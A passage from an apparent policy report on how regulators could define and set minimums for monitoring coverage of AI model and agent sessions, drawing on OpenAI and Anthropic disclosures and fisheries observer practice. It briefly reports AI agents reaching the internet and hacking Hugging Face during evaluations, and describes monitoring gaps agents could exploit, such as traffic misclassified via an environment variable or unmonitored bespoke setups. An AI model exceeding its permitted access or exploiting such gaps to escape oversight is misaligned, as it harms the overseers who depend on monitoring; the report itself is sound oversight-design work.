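Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep their prompts and replies after answering a request. The developer can still monitor each request while handling it, because the text passes through its computers. A rule can therefore require the developer to screen requests live, but anyone who wants to review a whole week of an agent's work has to ask the customer, the only party that may still have a copy.

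A hospital or defence ministry might run a licensed model on its own servers, with no connection to the developer. The developer could supply a monitor with the model, but the customer would have to run it and send back the results. A rule could require the customer to do so, or to report directly to the regulator if it won't share even aggregate counts with the developer.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case for monitoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but his ratings are based on major commercial providers, and he treats use on people's own hardware as a gap in their coverage. He also finds that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, can remove its built-in safeguards,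 although controls on a hosting platform can survive.

For open-weight models, the hosting platform is the most useful target for a coverage requirement, because a cloud company that serves a model to customers handles their requests and can monitor them much as a developer would. A coverage requirement has no effect on a model that someone runs on their own laptop.

| Type of use | Who could monitor | What a rule could ask |
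|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The developer during the request, the customer afterwards | Live screening with stored results, and customer logs for high-risk agents |
| Customer's premises | The customer | A monitor supplied by the developer, and counts from the customer |
| Open weights on a hosting platform | The platform | The same screening that developers must do |
| Open weights on a user's own hardware | Only the user | No coverage minimum |

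A developer shouldn't be able to report 99% coverage by silently leaving out customers whose use it can't see. The definition of the coverage figure should specify how such use counts in the denominator. At a minimum, the developer should list each type of use it can't see and, where it has sales or billing data, estimate the amount.

### Examining without exposing

Several designs let a firm examine use without keeping or revealing much of it. The simplest is a classifier that runs during the request and stores only a short record, which might contain a random session number, the time, the classifier's version, and whether it flagged the session. An inspector can count these records without reading any conversations.

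The drawback is that nobody can check later whether the classifier was right, or run a better monitor on last month's sessions. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text only when the classifier flags it. Suppose 2,000 of the invented firm's 10,000 daily agent sessions come from customers with zero data retention, and the classifier flags 1% of those sessions. The firm would store 2,000 short results and 20 transcripts a day. Customers would have to accept this exception in their contracts, and the text of harmful sessions the classifier missed would still be lost.

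This design helps with data minimisation but does less to satisfy Article 8. The filter in Scarlet would also have been automatic, and the Court of Justice still counted it as general monitoring.

Aggregate statistics reveal even less. A firm can report how many sessions it examined and flagged in each class of use, which a regulator needs anyway. But small counts may identify the people involved, as when a named hospital has one flagged session. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the published figures. If the noise is typically about 10 sessions, it hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

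### Monitoring bias without seeing who is who

Hiring software is especially hard to test for ethnic bias because the test requires data on applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) conclude that consent is the only exception likely to help, and that an employer generally can't rely on it because applicants may feel pressured to agree. The AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect bias, but only in the data sets used to develop a system. Writing before the EU adopted the Omnibus, they read its proposed exception as having the same limit. A provider could therefore have a duty under Article 72 to monitor for bias but no straightforward right to the data it needs.

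They propose a way around this with multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. It works as follows:

1. The hiring platform sends the applicant to a web page run by an independent third party, with a code in place of a name.
2. The applicant may tell the third party their ethnicity or another sensitive characteristic. The third party turns the answer into a number, and uses −1 for anyone who declines.
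3. The third party adds a random number to the answer and sends the total to the company that uses the hiring software. It keeps the negative of the random number for itself and deletes the original answer.
4. The two organisations run a joint calculation that combines their numbers in encrypted form. It leaves out everyone who declined and matches each group to the hiring results.
5. The calculation releases only group figures, such as the share of each group that passed, which the company then views on a dashboard with margins of error.

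For example, if an applicant's group has the number 3 and the random number is 58, the company receives 61 and the third party keeps −58. The two add up to 3, but neither organisation can work that out from its own number. The company can't tell who declined either, because it receives a number for everyone. For a group g, the pass rate is

(number of applicants in g who passed) / (number of applicants in g),

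where both counts include only people who shared their data.

The trial used a large European job platform's records of 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people between January and June 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes, which is fast enough to run every day. In a separate test on made-up data, the encrypted calculation gave almost exactly the same results as an ordinary one. A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues.

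The trial showed that the calculation works at scale, but it did not test the hardest parts. The company simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which applicants had already volunteered and which are not among the GDPR's specially protected data. The trial therefore could not show whether applicants would trust an outside body with their ethnicity. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) lists both the choice of that body and the need for a representative sample among the obstacles to real use. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, describe the protocol as validated in a real industrial deployment, but He and colleagues more accurately call their system a demonstrator.

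Voluntary sharing can badly distort the result. Suppose 2,500 people from each of two ethnic groups apply, and 30% of the first group pass but only 24% of the second. In the second group, 8% of those who passed share their data, but only 2% of those who were rejected do. The monitor sees 48 successful and 38 rejected applicants, and calculates a pass rate of 56%. If people in the first group share at the same rate whatever their result, their pass rate still appears as about 30%, so the second group seems to have done much better when it actually did worse.

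The legal design may make this more likely, because applicants are asked for consent only after they know their result, to avoid pressuring them. He and colleagues suggest statistical corrections for missing data, but these depend on assumptions about why people declined. A rule that accepts this kind of monitoring should require the firm to report the share of applicants in the calculation who gave their data and the share of applications the system processed.

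The protocol also assumes that both organisations are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the steps correctly but may try to learn what they can from the data they receive. It assumes they don't work together, since they could add their two numbers and recover an applicant's ethnicity. Burnat and Davidson point out that a regulated firm may behave strategically instead. A company could leave out a batch of rejected applicants or enter false hiring results, and the protocol would still produce a precise pass rate from the incomplete or false data.

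## Defining the coverage figure

Two firms can both report 99% coverage, both be honest, and mean quite different things by it. The figure is a fraction:

coverage = units that a monitor examined in time / all units that it should have examined

A rule has to define the unit, which units go in the denominator, what counts as examining a unit, the period, and which classes of use need their own fraction. If it leaves any of these open, each firm will choose for itself, probably based on what its logging system already counts.

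### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, which comes from agents that write and change code for its own staff. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor reads the full history, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. It then assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

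Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because employees were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, but the company could not yet confidently estimate how often the monitor misses something in real traffic.

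Unmonitored trajectories come mainly from agents in bespoke or local setups. If 0.1% of ten million trajectories are unmonitored, that is 10,000 trajectories. They matter more than a random selection would, because engineers tend to build a bespoke setup when the standard one blocks something they want to do, so these agents may well have unusual permissions.

The unit is also unclear. The 99.9% is a share of "traffic", while OpenAI gives its results in trajectories and conversations. Traffic could mean sessions, requests, or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If the unmonitored jobs are long, they could make up under 0.1% of sessions but several percent of tokens.

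The biggest limitation is that the denominator contains only internal coding. The 99.9% figure could be correct even if the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach were outside the denominator.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together a typical developer's controls from public documents and looked for gaps. They found fairly detailed public information on monitoring, but not enough to determine whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for agents that act so quickly, or whether the exclusions from coverage are acceptable.

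OpenAI has since expanded the denominator. Charnock and colleagues report that it now requires monitoring of training and evaluations that use tools and involve "sufficiently capable models". This covers nearly everything connected to tools if OpenAI sets the capability threshold low enough. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the company still claims to monitor its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, not all.

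OpenAI has also announced improvements that a coverage figure wouldn't show, because reading the same sessions more carefully may catch more without changing coverage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI watches agents' reasoning, tool access and actions more closely than before, and OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring reasoning.

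### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic is the only other developer that GovAI knew to have published information on this kind of after-the-fact monitoring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described automatic monitoring of Claude Code. Its August report gave separate rates for different kinds of traffic, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) sets out in a table. In simplified wording, the rates are:

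| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output only | All |
| Replies with written reasoning that show signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
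| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

Listing the rates by row looks worse than reporting 99.9%, but it is much more useful because readers can see which traffic Anthropic hardly examines. Combining the rates into a single figure requires knowing how much traffic is in each row.

Which row has more coverage depends on the definition. The top row appears to have full coverage, but its monitor reads only what the model wrote, not the request or the tool results the model was responding to. The 25% row has a lower rate, but its monitor receives more information.

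About half of the tokens from agent software reach the better-informed monitor at some point, according to rud.is. This can be true alongside a 25% sampling rate, probably because an agent's prompt usually repeats the session so far, so one late call can show the monitor much of what came before. If a session has ten high-impact calls and the system picks each with a 25% chance, independently, the chance that it picks at least one is

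1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94.

Anthropic could therefore describe the same monitoring as 25% of calls, about half of tokens, or 94% of sessions of that length.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company later extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use by its frontier models. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

### The unit

A session is a reasonable unit for measuring coverage of ordinary conversations. Agents are harder, because one session can contain hundreds of actions and the harm may come from how they combine. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that installs a software package, looks up a password and sends a request to an outside server. Because each step looks ordinary and the breach is visible only in the sequence, the Alliance recommends monitoring the whole chain of tool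 calls.

A rule that counts actions can make coverage of whole tasks look far better than it is. If each action has a 99% chance of being examined, independently of the others, the chance that the monitor examines all 100 actions in a task is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

The firm could use the same logs to report that it examined 99% of actions or 37% of tasks in full. If each task had 1,000 actions, it would almost never examine a whole task.

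Groups of agents need their own counting rule. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That could count as 10,000 sessions or as one, in which case it would hardly affect the coverage figure. It is probably better to count each agent separately and give them all a shared label, so that a monitor can still read their records together.

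### Why gaps cluster

The 37% figure assumes that gaps occur at random, action by action. Real gaps usually share a cause, such as a setting, an outage or a tool that nobody connected to the monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and logging of a biological-weapons filter across those chats. Anthropic later had a model scan the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

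When missed actions are clustered in the same tasks, the share of tasks examined in full changes. Suppose every task has the same number of actions, and a firm examines 99% of actions because it misses 1% of tasks entirely. It then examines 99% of tasks in full, which looks much better than 37%.

But a harmful task is far more likely to go unnoticed when gaps cover whole tasks. Suppose a harmful task includes three actions, any one of which would reveal the harm to the monitor. If 1% of actions go unexamined at random, the probability that all three are missed is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 1% of whole tasks go unexamined, the probability is one in 100. An agent or user that finds such a gap can also keep using it.

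Random gaps are still a problem when harm is visible only across a sequence of steps, since missing one step may be enough to hide it. A rule should therefore count an agent session as examined only if the monitor read all of it, and should also require the firm to report its largest gaps. For example, "99%, with the longest outage lasting 20 minutes" gives the regulator much more information than "99%" alone.

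### The denominator

The simplest mistake is to take the denominator from the monitor's own log. If the log lists 9,940 sessions and the monitor examined all of them, the firm reports 100% coverage, even if another 60 sessions never reached the log.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that different teams usually decide what an AI system can do and what its controls cover, and that the two diverge. He works for a software company and is arguing for a particular design, but his example is useful to drafters. An agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive data. The agent puts sensitive data into a web address and sends it through the browser, which the filter doesn't check. A firm that measured coverage as the share of outgoing emails checked could still report 100% coverage.

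The denominator should come from a system that counts use for a reason other than monitoring. The servers that run the model are a good candidate, because every request to a hosted model passes through them and the firm already needs their records for billing or capacity planning. The firm can match these records against the monitor's results to find the requests the monitor did not cover.

Firms may not know their own denominators well. When Anthropic searched its records for cyber evaluations in which models had reached the internet, it missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August 2026, while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents.

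The report should have a separate line for use that the developer can't see, so that this use isn't left out and the main figure can still be calculated.

### What counts as examined

That wider search also shows that a coverage figure depends on what counts as "examined". A simple scan checked all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. Anthropic could fairly say that it examined all 481 million if the scan counts, or 9.2 million if a model has to read the transcript.

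Coverage would be far lower still if only human review counted. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or 0.0001% at most.

These meanings are all valid, so the rule has to specify which one applies to each class of use. A fast classifier may be enough for public conversations, where a single exchange often shows the harm. For agent sessions, the monitor should have to read the prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results, along with any written reasoning the firm keeps. A six-hour coding job hasn't been examined if the monitor read only the start or received an incomplete record.

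A firm that examines a random 5% of a class should report its coverage of that class as 5%, even if every session had a chance of selection. A 5% sample may be enough for the purpose, in which case the minimum should be 5%.

The deadline needs a defined starting point. OpenAI's 30 minutes run from the end of a session, so the first action in a six-hour session may not be checked for six and a half hours. The clock should stop when the monitor stores its result. The response after that can take much longer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A firm should report these later delays, but separately from coverage.

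### The period

If traffic is steady, 99% coverage allows 7.2 unmonitored hours in a 30-day month and 21.6 in a 90-day quarter. A firm that reports quarterly could switch off its monitor for most of a day and still report 99%. Daily figures would prevent this, but they would give the regulator too many numbers, and the figures for small classes would fluctuate widely. A workable compromise is to report a monthly figure together with the figure for the worst single day.

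The rule must also assign each session to a period. If a session counts on the day it ends, an agent that runs for weeks stays out of the figures until it stops, and an agent that runs indefinitely is never counted. Splitting sessions every 24 hours solves this. Each further day then counts as a new session with its own deadline.

### Classes of use

Even with all these terms settled, an average can conceal a class that nobody monitors. Suppose the invented firm examines all 990,000 of its daily conversations and none of its 10,000 agent sessions:

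990,000 / 1,000,000 = 99.0%.

More generally, if a class makes up a share *w* of all use and overall coverage is *m*, all that the overall figure guarantees for that class is coverage of at least

1 − (1 − *m*) / *w*,

or zero if the result is negative. For the agent sessions, *w* is 0.01. An overall figure of 99.9% therefore guarantees only 90% coverage of agent sessions, and the firm would need 99.99% overall to guarantee 99%. It is much easier to set a separate minimum for each class, which is also how GovAI wants firms to report.

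Classes should depend on what the system could do during the session. "Enterprise" and "consumer" are sales categories, and an enterprise customer may only be asking for help with a letter. A regulator can better judge the possible damage by whether the system had access to tools, other people's data or the developer's own code. Too many classes would leave some with very few sessions, though. In a class with 20 sessions a month, one missed session lowers coverage to 95%, so coverage for very small classes should be reported as counts instead of percentages.

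### How firms can exploit the definition

The easiest way to inflate a coverage figure is to reclassify use. Suppose the invented firm examines 9,500 of its 10,000 daily agent sessions, which is 95% coverage. If it relabels the 500 unexamined sessions as ordinary conversations, its agent coverage rises to 100%, while its coverage of conversations falls only to 99.95%.

This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators test whether agents can cause their own traffic to be misclassified. The requirement should classify each session by the permissions recorded on the server and put any doubtful session in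 the class with the stricter minimum.

A firm can also leave sessions out of the coverage figure by calling them a test, a pilot or a preview. This is sometimes reasonable, since an automated check that sends the same harmless prompt a million times would far outnumber the real sessions. But tests can involve the newest models with the fewest safeguards. The rule should include all tests and pilots by default, give those with tool access their own class, and allow only exclusions on a published list that states how many sessions were excluded under each.

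Someone also has to be responsible for the list of exclusions. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe several systems that enforce a developer's rules, such as access controls and sandboxes, but not who writes those rules. Exclusions that are each sensible could similarly accumulate with no one clearly responsible for them, unless a named manager has to approve them and review the whole list.

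Splitting sessions is harder to spot. A firm that examines 9,000 of 10,000 agent sessions has 90% coverage. If it divides each examined session into ten and leaves the rest whole, the figure becomes

90,000 / 91,000 ≈ 98.9%.

Merging the 1,000 unexamined sessions into 100 gives the same result. A fixed rule for where sessions begin and end, which the firm applies before the monitor runs, removes most of the opportunity to inflate the figure this way. The firm should also report the number of tool calls in examined and unexamined sessions. If unexamined sessions suddenly contain ten times as many calls as examined ones, the regulator has reason to investigate.

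Finally, a firm can count records that it stored but never examined. A phrase such as "our monitoring system captures 100% of sessions" makes it easy to mistake stored sessions for examined ones. A session should count as examined only when there is a stored result with the time and the monitor's version, and stored records should have a separate column.

### A sample definition

The following wording is invented, and the times in it are placeholders.

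1. *Coverage* of a class of use in a calendar month is the number of sessions in that class that the monitor examined in time, divided by all sessions in that class that began in that month.
2. A *session* begins with the first request and ends after 30 minutes without activity or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. Activity after that point begins a new session. Each agent has its own session, and agents working together share a label.
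3. The developer counts *all sessions* from the records of the servers that run the model, before any decision about monitoring or sampling. Staff use, pilots, tests and training runs count unless they appear on the published list of exclusions.
4. The *class* of a session depends on the most powerful permission that the system had during it. In case of doubt, the stricter class applies.
5. The monitor has *examined* a session when it has read the complete record that the rule specifies for that class and stored a dated result. Storing a record, or making it available for sampling, is not examination.
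6. *In time* means within one hour of the end of the session.

A monthly report from the invented firm might then look like this, with figures added for its own agents and tests:

| Class | All sessions | Complete records | Examined in time | Coverage | Worst day | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversations | 29,700,000 | 29,690,000 | 29,640,000 | 99.8% | 97.9% | 25 minutes |
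| Customers' agent sessions | 300,000 | 299,400 | 298,500 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 50 minutes |
| Internal agent sessions | 60,000 | 59,700 | 58,200 | 97.0% | 81.0% | 4 hours |
| Internal tests and training with tools | 15,000 | 14,100 | 12,000 | 80.0% | 0% | 31 hours |

Below the table, the firm would list its exclusions, the use it cannot see, its tool-call counts, and any change to its monitor or counting method. The table has no total row because the total would be 99.8%, even though the firm examined none of the 31 hours of tests it ran with tools that month.

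## Setting the minimum: how much, how often and at what cost

After defining coverage, a regulator still has to set a numerical minimum for each class of use. The right minimum depends on how often harm occurs in that class and how quickly it does damage.

### The chance of a catch

Suppose *k* harmful sessions take place in a day, the firm examines a random share *p* of all sessions, and its monitor has recall *r*. The monitor then has a chance of *pr* of flagging any one harmful session. It misses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *pr*)^*k*, so the chance that it flags at least one is

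1 − (1 − *pr*)^*k*.

Suppose 20 of the invented firm's 1,000,000 daily sessions are harmful. If the firm examines a random 1% with a recall of 0.8, its chance of a catch on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^20 ≈ 0.15.

The first catch therefore takes about a week on average, by which time about 135 harmful sessions have taken place. The chance of no catch in two weeks is roughly one in ten.

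A 1% sample uses 10,000 examinations a day, exactly enough to cover every agent session. If all 20 harmful sessions are agent sessions, examining every agent session makes it almost certain that the monitor will catch at least one, and it should flag about 16. Examining only one agent session in ten, or 1,000 a day, would still give an 81% chance of catching at least one each day.

A drafter can also start from the chance of a catch and work out the sampling rate. For a 95% chance, the firm needs

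*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)) / *r*.

With a recall of 0.8, this gives:

| Harmful sessions in the class per day | Share the firm must examine |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 1 | Not achievable (full coverage gives 80%) |

Nobody knows *k* in advance, so the regulator has to decide the smallest number of harmful sessions a day that it wants the firm to notice. That decision depends on how bad the regulator judges each one would be.

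The formula assumes that the firm picks sessions at random, that nobody can predict which ones it will pick, and that the monitor's misses are independent of each other. The last assumption is the least likely to hold, because if all 20 sessions use the same trick, the monitor may detect all of them or none. If a recall of 0.8 means that it detects 80% of tricks, full coverage of the agent sessions gives an 80% chance of a catch instead of near certainty, and running the same monitor again doesn't help. The 1% sample is hardly affected, because its chance of a catch was only 15% to begin with. Beyond a certain level of coverage, a firm gains more from adding a different monitor than from examining more sessions.

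### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm examines *n* random sessions and finds no harm. If a share *q* of all sessions is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful session it examines, the chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of harmful sessions is about 3/*n*.

A clean sample of 10,000 therefore puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of harm, or 300 harmful sessions a day at the invented firm. With a recall of 0.8, the bound rises to 375. Thirty clean days in a row lower it to about 12 a day, but only if the rate of harm stayed the same all month, and an attack that began on the 29th could be much larger.

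Examining every agent session gives a much stronger result. With a recall of 0.8 and independent misses, the chance of missing both of two harmful sessions is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A clean day then rules out two or more harmful sessions at the same level of confidence.

A rule should require firms to report this upper bound whenever they report finding nothing. Readers reassured by "no harmful sessions found" would ask questions if the report added "no more than 375 a day".

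### Estimating a rate or catching an event

Over a year, the invented firm has 7,300 harmful sessions, and its 1% sample produces about 58 flags. That count would typically vary by about 8, or 13%, by chance, so the firm could estimate the yearly rate of harm fairly well if it knew its recall. It would also miss more than 7,200 harmful sessions.

A sample is therefore enough to estimate a rate, such as bias, the share of wrong answers, or drift (a gradual change in performance as the model's inputs change). It is also enough to catch common failures. If a faulty update spoils 5,000 sessions a day, a 1% sample should produce the first flag within about an hour.

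When the purpose is to estimate a rate, the smallest group determines how large the sample must be. The hiring example needed about 2,500 decisions from each group to show a gap of 6 percentage points clearly. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, a simple random sample must include 125,000 decisions to contain 2,500 from that group. Sampling the two groups separately requires only 5,000. The minimum for this kind of monitoring should therefore be a number of decisions per group instead of a percentage of all decisions. If a group has fewer decisions than that number, the sample should include all of them.

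Rare and severe events, such as help with a biological weapon, need close to complete coverage.

### Observers on fishing boats

Fisheries regulators have faced this choice for decades. They place trained observers on boats to record bycatch, roughly the part of the catch that the crew throws back dead, including protected animals such as dolphins. Observer coverage is usually the share of fishing trips with an observer on board.

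Curtis and Carretta's *ObsCovgTools* describes software that helps officials choose a level of observer coverage. For any level, it calculates the chance of seeing any bycatch if some occurs, the upper limit on total bycatch if observers see none, and the precision of the bycatch estimate. The first two are much the same as the quantities calculated above for AI sessions. They argue that the software was needed because people who design observer programmes often overlook rare events.

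The most quoted levels of observer coverage in fisheries come from *How Much Observer Coverage Is Enough to Adequately Estimate Bycatch?* (2003), in which Babcock, Pikitch and Hudson recommended at least 20% for common species and 50% for rare ones. They simulated fisheries, drew 500 random samples at each level of coverage, and looked for the level at which more than 90% of the samples gave an estimate within 10% of the true total bycatch. About 17% coverage was enough for a species whose bycatch equalled 35% of the catch, but a species below 0.1% needed more than 50%.

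These recommendations have several weaknesses, some of which the paper points out. The 50% figure looks too low even by the paper's own results. In its simulations, bocaccio, a depleted Pacific fish, required coverage "much higher than 50%". Bottlenose dolphins, of which observers had recorded only 12 captures in 1,876 trips, also required more than 50%.

A fixed percentage also doesn't account for the size of the fishery. In another simulation, a fishery with 1,000 trips a year needed 28% coverage and one with 10,000 needed 3.6%, although the larger fishery needed more observed trips (360 against 280). Coverage of around 1% gave good estimates for parts of a French trawl fishery. An AI developer with millions of sessions could estimate how often a common error occurs by checking far less than 1% of them.

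The simulations also assume that observers board a random selection of boats, while many programmes use boats whose operators volunteer. The simulations are designed to estimate the total, and observers at 50% coverage still miss about half of the individual events.

Later work supports higher levels of observer coverage for some species. *Assessing observer coverage levels for total bycatch estimates*, written for IATTC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, found that 30–40% coverage may be adequate for some common species, such as silky sharks, but that others need more than 80%. A paper for WCPFC, its counterpart in the western and central Pacific, concludes that 5% coverage may reveal that boats are catching some seabirds but not how often they catch a particular species. It reports that accuracy improves quickly up to about 20% coverage and more slowly after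 that.

People tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the numbers. The conservation group Oceana, which funded the work by Babcock and colleagues, states in *Fishery Observers* that fisheries "must have a minimum of 20 percent coverage" for accurate estimates. A drafter who used 20% for AI monitoring would be copying a number designed for a different purpose.

Officials sometimes require 100% coverage. Babcock and colleagues give the example of tuna boats in the eastern Pacific, each with its own limit on dolphin deaths. An estimate for the whole fleet can't show which boat exceeded its limit. Similarly, a developer that checks only a sample of AI sessions can't identify every customer whose access it should suspend.

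Available funding often determines how much is monitored. The US congressional watchdog GAO found that coverage ranges from zero to 100% of trips depending on the fishery, and fisheries officials told GAO that funding can drive the differences. An observer has to spend the whole trip at sea, so covering twice as many trips costs roughly twice as much. Software can examine an AI session far more cheaply, so there is much less reason to accept 20% coverage.

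### What automatic monitoring costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have the best-documented costs. The first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. To estimate such overhead, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) took 1,000 random exchanges from real Claude.ai traffic, averaged their length in tokens, and calculated the cost of running the classifiers on them. The method covers only computing, not engineers, storage or reviewers.

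Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the newer version's overhead at roughly 1%. The technical paper behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supports a large fall but gives overhead only in relative terms. Its final system has 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead, and 3.5% of the 2025 system's 23.7% is about 0.8%, which fits the claim. The match is approximate because the paper's "previous generation" appears to differ somewhat from the 2025 system. It refused 0.073% of real queries, while the 2025 paper reported 0.38%.

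Most of the saving comes from examining most traffic cheaply. If a first check costs *c*₁ per session, a second costs *c*₂, and the first check passes on a share *e* of sessions, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In an intermediate version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier used three quarters of that. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate model. Monitoring then takes substantial compute only for the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes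 on.

The saving did not obviously weaken the system. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found three or four, so part of the improvement may be luck.

The 1% estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model, so a regulator shouldn't assume it holds for all monitoring. The same classifier would add closer to 5% to the cost of a model that is a fifth as expensive to run. The classifier also covers only one family of harms, and judging what an agent did probably takes a more capable monitor.

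Such monitors are much more expensive. Anthropic calculated on its alignment blog that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to Sonnet's running cost. OpenAI describes its monitoring of tool use as a significant computing cost but gives no figure. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI also has a model called Safety Reasoner, which is so expensive that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what it assesses, and that OpenAI sometimes runs it separately from the reply to avoid delays.

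The cost also depends on the length of the sessions. Suppose an agent session at the invented firm uses 50 times as much computing as a conversation. Agent sessions, which are 1% of all sessions, then account for about a third of the firm's computing. If a strong monitor adds 25% to the cost of whatever it reads, running it on everything adds 25% to the total bill, while running it on agent sessions alone adds about 8%. Screening the conversations with a cheap cascade adds less than 1%. The firm could therefore examine every session, using the stronger monitor on the agents, for about 9%. That is a significant expense, but it may be reasonable for a firm whose agents can change customers' files.

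### What people can review

Reviewers' time runs out much sooner than computing power. Suppose the firm's monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless sessions, a rate borrowed from the share of real queries that Anthropic's newer classifiers would have refused. The monitor would then raise 500 false alarms a day, along with about 16 correct flags. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 86 hours, or the full working day of 11 people, and 97% of the flags would be false. Agent sessions can take much longer than ten minutes to understand.

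Such work wears people out. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that qualified experts are hard to hire and that keeping a person in the loop raises costs.

If the firm has only five reviewers, they can handle 240 flags a day. The firm can leave the rest unread or make the monitor less sensitive until it produces only 240, which lowers recall. Coverage stays at 100% in both cases. A high coverage minimum could make monitoring worse if the firm pays for the extra examinations by cutting its review team. The rule should also limit how many flags may remain unreviewed and for how long, and require the firm to report any change in the monitor's sensitivity.

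### How often and how soon

When a monitor runs in batches, the time between batches determines how long sessions wait to be examined. With a batch every 24 hours, a harmful session waits 12 hours on average and 24 at worst, plus the time the batch takes to run. A firm that has to examine sessions within an hour must therefore run its monitor more often than hourly, so a separate rule on frequency adds little.

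Statistical tests are different, because running them more often can cause more false alarms. If hiring software is fair and the provider tests it every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get two or three false alarms a year. Daily tests would produce about 18. The provider also needs enough new decisions between tests. If the software makes 500 decisions a week about each group, it takes five weeks to collect the 2,500 per group used in the example. A quarterly test, with an extra one after each major update, would suit that provider better than a weekly one, unless the provider uses stricter thresholds.

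Rao and colleagues also report calls for "deviation thresholds", meaning limits agreed in advance that trigger a review or correction. Without them, a provider can run every scheduled test without acting on the results.

For rare events, the acceptable delay depends on how quickly the damage becomes permanent. An agent can delete a customer's backups in seconds, so the monitor has to approve that action beforehand. If an agent sends one harmful email a minute, a 30-minute delay allows 30 of them and a 24-hour delay allows 1,440. Someone who spends weeks gathering small pieces of weapons advice leaves more time for review, but the monitor may have to examine many of their sessions together.

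Long sessions need checks while they are still running, which can mean a lot of repeated reading. If a monitor rereads the whole record every hour during a six-hour job, it reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 hours of activity instead of 6. If it does so every half hour, it reads 39. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids much of this repetition, and Cunningham and colleagues use a form of this to check replies as the model writes them. Reading only the newest part takes even less computation, but the monitor may then miss harm that builds up over several steps.

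### Tiers by risk

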